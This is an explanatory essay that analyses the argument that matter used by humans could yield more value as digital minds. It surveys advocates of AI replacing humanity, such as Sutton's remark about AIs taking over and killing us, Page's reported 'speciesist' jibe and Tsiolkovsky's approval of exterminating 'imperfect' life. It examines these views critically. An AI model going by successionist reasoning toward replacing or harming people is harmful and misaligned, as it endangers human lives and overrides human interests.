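# Are human lives worth less than the spread of intelligence through space? The argument from value per unit of matter

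## What does the argument say?

The argument from value per unit of matter is an ethical argument about the best use of the universe's matter and energy. Earth's roughly eight billion people, and the soils, forests and oceans that keep them alive, require a certain mass and a steady supply of energy. Engineers could perhaps one day use the same mass and energy to build minds that experience more than those people do, or experience better things. Some philosophers and technologists think this would be a better use of the material. A few go on to conclude that people now alive count for very little in decisions about the far future, or that humanity ought at some point to make way for such minds.

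Value per unit of matter, or efficiency, is the amount of good that a given supply of mass or energy produces. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, defines efficiency similarly, as moral value per unit of resource. The definition leaves open what is good, so someone who valued only cathedrals could rank planets by cathedrals per tonne. The argument uses five premises to get from efficiency to a conclusion about the worth of human beings.

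1. **Experience.** Good experience is the only thing good in itself, and bad experience the only thing bad in itself.
2. **Addition.** The value of an outcome is the sum of the experience in it, and the same amount counts the same whoever has it, wherever and whenever they live.
3. **Substrate.** The material of a mind makes no difference to how much its experiences count.
4. **Scarcity.** Matter and energy are limited, and an advanced civilisation could rearrange them.
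5. **Yield.** Some other arrangements would produce more good experience per unit of matter than human beings and their ecosystems do.

Together, these claims entail that, other things equal, the rearranged matter makes for a better outcome than the people did, but they do not yet entail that anyone should act on this.

### The premises one at a time

The **Experience** premise is close to hedonism, which *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines as the view that well-being consists only in the balance of positive over negative conscious experience. The argument also needs the claim that only well-being adds to the value of an outcome, so that a forest or a language counts only through the experiences of those who enjoy it. Many people reject the premise because they think that friendship, knowledge or achievement is good in its own right. Even without this premise,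 Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste*, a theory that also values relationships, character and beauty can lead to the same conclusion, provided that its goods add up across beings and do not lose value with time. The argument compares humans with digital minds, which run on computer hardware and are assumed to be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds could outdo humans at friendship and achievement as well as at pleasure.

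The argument depends more on **Addition** than on any other premise, and Addition combines several distinct commitments. The plainest is impartiality, the claim that a given quantity of wellbeing is equally valuable no matter whose it is. Another is that wellbeing can be summed across individuals. An impartial person could still deny that any number of mild headaches adds up to something worse than one death, the example *Types of Utilitarianism* uses to illustrate the refusal to add. That refusal is less effective against this argument because the rival beings stand to gain whole lives, not relief from headaches.

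Views also differ on whose wellbeing to count. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it. *Population Ethics*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a hundred people at a wellbeing level of 10 and two hundred at a level of 5. The two outcomes are equally good because each contains 1,000 units of wellbeing. So we can improve the world either by making existing people better off or by adding new people with good lives. By contrast, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." This is the thought behind person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

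Impartiality does not settle the choice between these two views. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can care about a stranger as much as about her own brother and still see no loss when a happy being is never created. The argument needs the total view, or something near it, because most of the minds it weighs against human lives do not exist. A person-affecting view also protects humans only until highly efficient digital minds exist. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, those minds would then be existing beings, and the person-affecting objection to counting them would no longer apply.

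**Substrate** is usually stated as a principle that Shulman and Bostrom adopt: two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what implements them. The principle covers a computer that feels what a person feels, but leaves open whether any computer could feel.

**Scarcity** is the least contentious of the five. Bostrom opens his paper by describing suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while usable energy is permanently lost.

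**Yield** is an uncertain empirical claim. Shulman and Bostrom use the name super-beneficiary for a being that turns resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency, and they give a hypothetical example. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a collection of expert forecasts, take it as a reasonable working assumption that digital minds will at first be about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and will then improve. If that is right, Yield is false of the first digital minds and true of later ones. Caviola and Saad also note that much of the expected advantage could vanish if wellbeing depends on how long an experience lasts by the clock, and not on how long it feels. A digital mind that lived through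 a thousand subjective years in one calendar year would then gain no extra wellbeing from its speed.

### Four conclusions

People who cite the argument draw very different things from it. In rising order of what they would license, the conclusions are these:

- **Filling.** Matter that now supports nobody should support minds with good experiences.
- **Risk.** People may put present lives at risk to bring that about.
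- **Replacement.** Humanity should let itself be replaced by beings that make better use of the matter.
- **Killing.** People may kill other people to the same end.

An author can consistently accept one of these without accepting the next, because each relies on different premises and most need a principle that the five premises do not provide.

Filling needs the fewest premises. Experience, Addition and Scarcity are enough to show it, because a barren planet produces no good experience and almost any population with lives worth living would be an improvement. Substrate and Yield can both be false. Bostrom makes this point with a version of his estimate that counts only biological humans, about ten billion of them around an average star. Someone can also accept Filling and firmly intend to leave inhabited places alone. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post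 on an effective altruism forum, proposes sending out self-copying probes to turn the universe's unthinking matter into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. The post would still spare every solar system that contains life, partly as a hedge in case pleasure is not all that matters.

Reaching Risk requires a rule about gambles. The standard candidate is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding the products, and choosing the option with the highest total. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) shows how large a risk this rule can favour. It values extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve at 1, and calls any future above 0.9 a eutopia. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is then worth at least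 0.54. If only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, many that seem wonderful to us score below 0.5, and the gamble beats a guarantee of any of them. Forethought presents this as a consequence of its way of measuring value, and grants that the underlying view is not intuitively obvious. Someone who accepts this measurement has learned which prospect to hope for, but not whether anyone may impose a 40 per cent chance of extinction on people who did not agree to it.

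The rule can also favour caution. Bostrom applied expected value to the same stakes and calculated that reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. A utilitarian who wants space settled should therefore care far more about safety than speed.

Replacement uses all five premises. It now needs Substrate and Yield because people are already using the matter in question. Shiller takes this position in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He thinks resources such as land and energy could be "more effectively spent" on artificial creatures with better lives. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines humanity dwindling in comfort over generations.

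To justify killing, the argument also needs a principle about how to act. *Types of Utilitarianism* defines consequentialism as the view that one ought always to promote overall value. Someone who accepts this view and the five premises has no reason in principle to stop at persuasion, though they may have strong practical reasons to. Someone who believes in side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person regardless of the good that would result, can accept every premise and still refuse to kill. Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to hand them all resources and "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and favour a compromise in which humans keep a small share of a very large total.

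### Two ways to mark a life down

Two different operations make human lives look cheap in this argument, and writers often run them together.

The *efficiency discount* lowers the value assigned to a life because the same resources could support more or better experience. Suppose a lighthouse keeper's generator could instead run fifty digital minds, each as happy as she is. Her life is as good as it was before anyone invented the minds, but on the total view, using a year of electricity to support her now produces one happy year and forgoes fifty.

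The *scale discount* gives present lives less weight because they are a tiny share of all the value the future could hold. Imagine a town of a thousand people and a future with room for a trillion more, all ordinary humans who live no better than the townspeople and use no fewer resources each. The town is a billionth the size of that future. A project that raised the chance of that future by one in a million would be worth a million lives in expectation, which is a thousand times the loss of the whole town.

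Either discount can apply without the other. The lighthouse case involves no cosmic future, and in the town case nobody is more efficient than anybody else. The discounts also face different objections. Measurements of how much energy a digital mind needs are relevant only to the lighthouse case, and doubts about whether anyone can steer the far future are relevant only to the town case. Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) contains both discounts within a few paragraphs. He writes that biological life yields pleasure and pain "at a very low density" compared with what technology could achieve, and that if civilisations spread hedonium across the galaxy, life on Earth would be negligible in a hedonistic utilitarian's total.

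Time discounting, which means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later, weakens the argument. At a rate of one per cent a year, a trillion lives three thousand years from now would count for about a tenth of one life today, so the town would be spared. Defenders of the argument usually reject discounting. Bostrom's conditions include that there is none, though he thinks his conclusion could still hold with a modest amount. Forethought includes a wrong discount rate among the mistakes that could ruin an otherwise good future, because people who discounted would use up their resources quickly when slower use would have achieved more.

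### Experience or intelligence?

Some writers who seem to make this argument value something other than experience. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological growth, draws on a thermodynamic story in which matter organises itself to capture energy and copy its own patterns. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding text, present this as a physics-first view. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post about that physics, quotes their aim of following the "will of the universe" towards "greater and smarter civilizations" that extract more free energy and convert it to utility. They want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, had forecast a similar process, in which robots would spread through space and competition would reward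 those that put matter into "ever more refined and useful forms", which need not be capable of feeling.

Suppose a fleet of machines converts an asteroid belt into processors. The processors prove theorems, design better processors and bargain shrewdly with one another, but none of them feels anything. Someone who values intelligence or complexity as such would see this as a great gain over bare rock, but to someone who values experience, the belt would still be worth nothing, and the change would be a loss if the machines had displaced even one contented village. Conversely, matter that felt intense pleasure and never had a thought would be close to ideal on the experience version of the argument and close to worthless on the other.

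Jezos and bayeslord respond to the worry about unfeeling machines by predicting that "zombie" intelligences will be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. That prediction could be wrong. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that digital minds will have strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. A proof that computers cannot feel would defeat the experience version's case for digital minds, but not the intelligence version's. Defenders of the intelligence version would still have to explain why a universe full of clever machinery would be good if nothing mattered to anyone in it.

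## Who has argued this, and who argues it now?

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) combined most of the five premises about a century ago, with experience as the thing he valued. He was a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga who worked out how liquid-fuelled rockets could carry people into space, and Soviet propaganda made him a hero for this work. He also wrote a great deal of philosophy and printed some of it in small booklets at his own expense. The historian Michael Hagemeister writes in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* that Tsiolkovsky saw space travel only as a means to perfect humanity and reach "eternal bliss".

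### Tsiolkovsky's feeling atoms

Tsiolkovsky thought that all matter feels. In *Theorems of Life*, written between 1928 and 1930, he argued that humans, dogs, fish, insects, bacteria and minerals form a chain with no obvious place where feeling stops, so even an atom must feel a little. He thought an atom in a stone barely feels, a state he called nonbeing, but when the same atom enters an animal's brain, it feels what the animal feels. How much it can feel depends on the brain's size and, above all, its organisation. The argument from the chain is weak, because a gradual series can end in something that lacks the property it began with, as dusk ends in darkness. But anyone who accepts it can speak of value per unit of matter almost literally, since each atom is better off in some arrangements than in others.

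He also had versions of Scarcity and Yield. *Zhivaya vselennaya* ("The Living Universe"), an essay that its online publisher dates to 1923 and Hagemeister to about 1918, describes how a united humanity would remake the Earth. Labour armies would clear the wild nature of the equatorial countries and plant crops. The oceans would evaporate and collect as ice at the poles, freeing the seabed for fields and mines. Each person would live off a hundred square metres of land. Animals would disappear, except for a few that scientific institutions kept in comfort. People would then settle the space around the Sun, whose energy Tsiolkovsky thought could feed two billion times as many beings as the Earth does. The Earth does intercept roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

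The settlers in this essay "liquidate" failed life on other planets. Tsiolkovsky explains the word as a merciful end to suffering, like the one humans had already given to animals and imperfect people at home. In other solar systems, he writes, the imperfect die out painlessly and leave no offspring. *The Cosmic Philosophy*, written in May 1935, a few months before his death, is harsher. Advanced beings who find a planet with primitive animals "destroy it as much as possible without suffering" and install their own perfect breed. He says they can do this in a few years or even days. That is too fast for a population to die out childless, so he accepted Killing, at least for animals. Hagemeister, drawing on the booklets, reports that Tsiolkovsky also wanted to eliminate physically and morally defective humans, and that he compared this to a gardener's weeding.

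Tsiolkovsky thought advanced beings had not done this to the Earth because they leave a few promising planets alone. Late developers, he argued, may produce something better. The Earth suffers in the meantime, but he applied the scale discount to this pain, calling the sum of such suffering "imperceptible in the ocean of happiness of the whole cosmos".

The modern argument has no counterpart to Tsiolkovsky's belief that the creatures destroyed would lose nothing, because their atoms would come to life again in better bodies. He thought that what was good for the cosmos was good for the atom, so he could describe the removal of imperfect life as "true egoism". On the total view, a being who dies to make room for a happier one does lose, and the total rises only because someone else gains more. Tsiolkovsky never had to defend such a trade, because he thought the atoms of the destroyed creatures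 would themselves benefit. This reasoning requires each of us to be our atoms; otherwise, he was recommending that some beings be killed for the benefit of others. Yet by his own account the atoms remember nothing of their earlier lives, and a body replaces its atoms many times before it dies.

### Moravec and de Garis

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec forecast a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and then to go far beyond us. This did not alarm him, because he thought of the machines as our descendants. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), quotes him calling them "ourselves in more potent form".

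This is an argument from kinship, and it needs neither Experience nor Addition. Parents can be glad to leave their house to their children without believing that the children will get more happiness from it. But parents usually choose to pass on the house, and they usually get to live out their lives in it. Moravec seems to have wanted something similar for people. In his preview of *Robot*, the book that updated *Mind Children*, he says it suggests arrangements for "a comfortable human existence in a fully automated economy". According to a 1997 mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, he also expected AIs in space to leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. So he welcomed a form of Replacement without calling for anyone's death, though he expected AIs to leave the Earth alone only temporarily.

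Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, expected a war between two camps. His book draft *The Artilect War* (2001) describes the Cosmists, who want to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, and the Terrans, who want to stop them. His later paper of the same title puts an artilect's mental capacities at "trillions of trillions of times above the human level" and adds the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he said that Cosmists think it is human destiny to progress to the next level.

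He comes closest to Yield in the same interview. He said that if engineers could store one bit on every atom in a grain of sand and switch each bit a trillion times a second, the grain would compute about a billion times as much as a human brain. That claim is about computation per unit of matter, but the argument requires one about good experience per unit of matter.

Although de Garis advocated building artilects, he wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) that the long term "terrifies me and keeps me awake at night", and that he saw no way to avoid a "gigadeath" war, one that kills billions. He thought the economic and military pressure to build artilects would probably be irresistible. Someone can accept this prediction about what people will do and still think the Terrans have the better moral case.

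### Advocates today

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closer to the argument from value per unit of matter than most current advocates do. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). According to Samuel, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss we could never dream of, we should let it.

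Faggella's question relies on Experience, Substrate, and a version of Yield in which some minds are better because they spread further and feel more deeply, not because they use less matter. It supports only Filling, since AI could carry consciousness to other stars while people went on living here. To support Replacement, he would need a reason why humans and AI can't both continue. The obvious candidate is that they compete for the same resources, which brings back Scarcity and the comparison of yields.

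Other people at the symposium had different reasons. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so these remarks are anonymous. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, but expected only some of them to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The researcher's reasoning is closer to Moravec's appeal to kinship than to Faggella's argument about the flame.

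Samuel met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the event, along with staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy, and concludes that such views are not fringe. But attendance at an invitation-only event is poor evidence of how many people hold them, and some guests came to disagree, including Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who told the room that AI should remain a tool. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold the view but that those who do have great influence. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports Lanier's comment in a summary of a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price.

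Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, talks less about feeling. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a talk in which he imagined AIs taking over and killing us all. He asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, and called it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last for ever. In the interview with Price that Landymore summarises, he said that we are "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but may not always be. If we were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he thought it "would be OK" if we were gone.

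Sutton did not say what would make one universe better than another, so it is hard to tell which premises he accepts. His remark about arrogance does not justify killing people, because even if humans have no right to remain for ever, they could still have a right not to be killed. Like Moravec, Sutton compares AIs to children, and he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn theirs off. The comparison is a reason to care about AIs if they are anything like children, but it does not justify AIs in killing humans.

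Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the pen name Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism. Samuel quotes him as saying that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and as calling it a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. His view differs from the Substrate premise, despite the similar wording, because that premise concerns the worth of experiences, while Verdon is concerned with intelligence and the capture of energy. Even if the movement's founding text is right that the universe favours matter that captures more energy, it doesn't follow that we should help it along.

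The evidence that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has argued this comes from other people's recollections. In April 2026, Elon Musk described a 2015 conversation with Page while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. According to *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, carried by Aaj News, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

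Musk had an interest in telling the story, because it supported his account of why he founded OpenAI, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told". In a milder version, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Musk's birthday party that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution (*Life 3.0*, cited by Landymore by way of Price). In a press account that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Page welcomes digital life in every version, but he says outright that human extinction would be fine only in Musk's.

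Tsiolkovsky and Faggella both value experience. Mindplex's *The elephant at Starbase* (2025) does too, and calls filling the universe with "superintelligent consciousness" our destiny and duty. The essay argues only for Filling, and asks space enthusiasts to learn to see the machines as persons. Sutton and de Garis's Cosmists seem to value intelligence. Moravec and Page care most about the course of evolution, and Verdon values both intelligence and the process that produces it. Someone who doubts that evolution's direction is a guide to what is good therefore has a reply to Moravec, Page and Verdon, but not to Faggella.

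None of the current advocates in this group compares the resources humans and machines would need for the same amount of wellbeing. That comparison comes from the philosophers, including Shiller, who defends Replacement, and Bostrom, who estimates how many lives the future could hold. The public case for succession relies much more on scale and destiny than on efficiency.

### Musk and the bootloader

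In his testimony Musk called Page's attitude "insane", but his own view is less clear from his posts. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, traces his use of the bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and prepares it for the main program, as a metaphor. On 3 August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. On 2 April 2025 he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, without expressing hope or regret. Two months later, in a remark quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

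Then, on 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reproduces the post and several reactions to it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found it terrifying and wrote that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a "successor species". Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long criticised such ideas, reports that many people read the post as saying that superintelligence should replace us. Torres offers no milder reading and discusses the post as one of Silicon Valley's "replacement narratives".

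Musk may have meant that superintelligence would replace humanity, but his one-sentence post doesn't mention replacement or a successor species. It also doesn't say whether people would still be around when the superintelligence reached the stars. Davis points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, which stops running once its work is done. On that reading, humanity survives with nothing important left to do. Many people would hate that too, but it isn't extinction. Musk called the spread of superintelligence *a* success condition, so he may think there are others, such as human survival. He also didn't say whether the superintelligence would feel anything, and on the experience version of the argument, the project's value depends on that.

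Musk's other statements do not make his position clear. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning while still speaking of the risks of AI. In 2014 he hoped that we were not a biological bootloader for machine intelligence, and he now describes that as a role in which we could succeed. If he also thinks that our disappearance would be an acceptable loss, he now holds the view he attributed to Page, but he does not say so in the post.

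### Is "successionism" the right word?

Journalists have begun to call people like Faggella "AI successionists". Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), objects that the word covers only one way for our species to end, in which we build machines unrelated to us and they displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that and want to become the new beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that we must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits.

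Torres is right that these are different goals, and de Garis had already put the Cyborgs in a separate camp. Samuel's article makes a similar distinction when it describes the guests, but not in its opening definition of successionists. The difference also matters to the argument. The five premises don't take into account who has the good experiences, so they rank a universe of uploaded humans level with an equally happy universe of strangers. On a person-affecting view, the two are very different. If uploading preserves the person, the people now alive get to enjoy the future in the first universe, whereas in the second, strangers replace them.

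Torres goes further and calls the people who want to be transformed "pro-extinctionists" too. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans live alongside their enhanced successors, from a "replacement view", on which the successors replace them, and argues that coexistence would not last. Ordinary humans would be useless to the new beings and would go on using up finite resources, so the new beings would have no reason to keep them. This reasoning is close to the efficiency discount, but Torres uses it to forecast how powerful beings would behave, not to justify that behaviour. The forecast may be correct, but we cannot infer from it what Altman or Amodei want. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Someone who wants coexistence and wrongly believes it can last has made a serious mistake, but does not favour extinction.

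### Why the view spreads

Kulveit attributes the view's appeal to the discomfort it relieves. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they build it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or find extinction too dreadful to think about for long. Successionism eases this discomfort because it holds that the builders are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people can assemble it from ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for human cruelty, the fight against prejudice extended to machines, and the notion that progress is unstoppable.

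Kulveit supports this with quotations, not surveys or experiments, but it is plausible, and a much older text fits part of it. Tsiolkovsky called his own teaching comforting and wrote that it deserved to spread "like a healing balm". He was consoling people about death and suffering, not AI, so his case supports the general idea that comfort helps such doctrines spread, but not the claim that tension over AI drives this one.

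Kulveit's account does not bear on whether the view is true, and he says at the outset that he is not examining that question. A comforting belief can be true, as when a patient is relieved to hear that a lump is harmless. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in an appendix, and they do not depend on the psychology. One commenter complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that a very similar essay could explain why people believe AI is dangerous. Kulveit replied that this was a valid criticism and that he could have used several different ideologies as examples.

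## How much value could the same matter and energy produce?

The size of the efficiency discount depends on a comparison that one formula can set out:

> value = resources × share that reaches a mind × value per unit that reaches it

Energy is easier to count than matter, so we measure resources as the power, in watts, that somebody has captured and put to use. The *share* is the fraction of that power that runs a mind rather than a stomach, a tractor or a cooling fan. The *value per unit* is how much good experience each joule produces when it runs a mind.

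Machines could in principle do better than human life on all three terms. They could use energy that now goes to waste, do without the body and farmland that keep a brain running, and produce more or better experience from each joule. These gains multiply, so together they can look overwhelming. But the evidence differs greatly from one gain to the next, and only some of the gains would leave anyone worse off.

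### Energy that now goes to waste

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Chamie (2026), in *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion*, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion, so all human brains together use about 166 billion watts. Kennewell and McDonald, in *The Solar Constant*, give the Sun's output as 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts 1.75 × 10¹⁷. Human brains use power equal to roughly a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about one part in two quadrillion of the Sun's total output. That total would be enough to power about 2 × 10²⁵ brains at 20 watts each.

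Nearly all of this gain comes from sunlight that misses the Earth. No one would have to give up anything for it, since collectors around the Sun could let the Earth's light through and lose only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The gain supports Filling, but it gives no reason to value the people already here any less, because they were never using that energy.

Photosynthesis captures only about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but much of the rest warms the surface and drives winds and ocean currents. A civilisation that covered the land with solar collectors would deprive plants of light and everything that eats them of food.

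Matter also limits how many minds there can be. An average adult weighs about 65 kilograms and gets about 130 watts from food. If the Sun's whole output fed people at that rate, their bodies alone would weigh about thirty times as much as the Earth. So even where energy is plentiful, more minds could exist if each needed less mass.

### What it takes to keep one brain running

Only 20 of those 130 watts go to the brain. The rest powers the other organs and physical activity. A brain that could function without a body would need about a sixth of the energy.

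The losses are much larger on the farm. Our World in Data (2024) puts the world's farmland at 48 million square kilometres, or about 5,800 square metres per person. NASA Earth Observatory gives the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere as about 1,360 watts per square metre facing the Sun, or a quarter of that when averaged over the whole globe, including the night side. So one person's share of farmland would receive about two million watts if the atmosphere reflected and absorbed none. If the crops capture 0.1 per cent, they store about 2,000 watts. The person eats only 130 of those watts, partly because more than three-quarters of the land is used for livestock, and 20 reach the brain.

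How wasteful a human life looks depends on how much of this we count as its upkeep:

| What counts as upkeep | Power per person | Share that reaches the brain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 130 watts | about 1 in 6 | 6.5 times |
| Sunlight on farmland | 2 million watts | about 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 times |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 21 million watts | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million times |

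The last row counts the energy used by all the planet's forests and oceans as energy used to support people, though forests and oceans also support other animals. Whether anyone may clear an ecosystem to recover that energy is a separate moral question.

These gains are all upper limits, because solar panels waste most of the light that falls on them, and computers need cooling, repairs and factories. If panels on one person's farmland delivered a tenth of the sunlight as electricity, they would supply 200,000 watts, lowering the limit for farmland from 100,000 times to 10,000 times.

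The human side of the comparison can also improve. People who ate less meat would need much less land, and someone whose food came from a solar-powered factory might need very little. Most of the waste in the farmland row happens before anyone eats the food, so a large part of the gain would come from better farming, which humanity could adopt without replacing anyone.

### Could a chip run a mind on less power than a brain?

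The 10,000-fold ceiling assumes that a digital mind would use 20 watts, as a brain does. Nobody knows how much power one would use, but a rough estimate is the number of operations a brain performs each second multiplied by the energy a computer needs for each operation.

One response reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the fastest supercomputer in 2023, Frontier, drew 21 million watts to perform 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, one digital mind would need about 12,000 watts, or 600 times as much as a brain. The panels on one person's farmland would power 16 such minds.

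Ma and Guo (2026) give a much higher estimate in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They modelled clusters of neurons as spheres, the arrangement that used the least energy in their simulations, and calculated that a human brain could perform up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. By that estimate, a machine like Frontier would need 78 million watts to match one brain. Powering one digital mind would take solar panels on the farmland that feeds nearly 400 people, so on present hardware the efficiency discount would favour humans.

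Chips will improve, but physics may limit how far they can overtake the brain. The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer must give off, at a given temperature, to erase one bit of information. In *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, a commentary on the study, Wang (2026) reports that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, and that the limit for the same work is 2.37 watts. Current chips are about a billion times above their own limit. If these figures are right, a perfect machine that did all of the brain's computing would still need about an eighth of the brain's 20 watts. But if the brain performs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, the minimum by the same calculation is below 0.0005 watts, and machines could eventually be about 50,000 times as energy-efficient as the brain.

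The possible gain per joule therefore ranges from a factor of eight to tens of thousands, depending on a number neuroscientists have not settled. Ma and Guo's figure is a maximum from a simplified model. Operations per second may also be a poor measure of what neurons do, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory get below the Landauer limit, though the same paper says they would probably be too slow to be useful.

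Better software might help more than better chips. The survey includes an estimate by the research group Epoch that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, software alone would close a 600-fold gap in about six years, and the gap implied by Ma and Guo's figure in about fourteen. But Epoch measured how much computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. A program that gets the same answers in fewer steps might leave out the steps that produce experience, assuming computers can have experiences at all.

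### Routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which a digital mind could get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. They consider their conclusion robust because they expect at least one of the nine to work. The four that come up most often are copying, low upkeep, intensity and speed, and they affect different parts of the formula.

Software can be copied as fast as someone can supply the hardware, so a population of digital minds could grow within years as much as a human population does over centuries. But the forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that copying doesn't make minds more efficient, since a thousand copies need a thousand times as much hardware. Copying puts idle resources to use sooner, and it may even lower the value each joule produces. Shulman and Bostrom expect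 owners to delete outdated minds and replace them with newer ones, so many minds would die soon after they began. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts a life short, these deaths count against the total.

Lower upkeep leaves a larger share of resources for the mind itself. Shulman and Bostrom think that the hardware for a digital mind will probably come to cost much less than a brain and body, and that virtual goods will cost less than houses and transport. According to the forum post, they offer little evidence beyond the falling price of computers. Price is also an imperfect guide to resource use, because a cheap computer can still draw 12,000 watts.

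More intense pleasures would raise the value of each joule. Natural selection gave humans pleasures that fade through boredom and tolerance, and Shulman and Bostrom suspect that it also made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal matters nearly as much because starving takes weeks. An engineer designing a mind could leave out the boredom and make its pleasures as strong as our worst pains. One objection in the forum post is that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever. A hedonist could accept that, but someone who thinks a good life contains a balance of different goods would rank this mind below an ordinary human.

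Some of the other ways to get more value from the same matter and energy work only on particular theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, engineers could build a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. That desire would already be satisfied, so satisfying it would take no more matter or energy. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the theory, or to count only some desires. Either way, how much value a joule can produce depends on philosophy as well as engineering.

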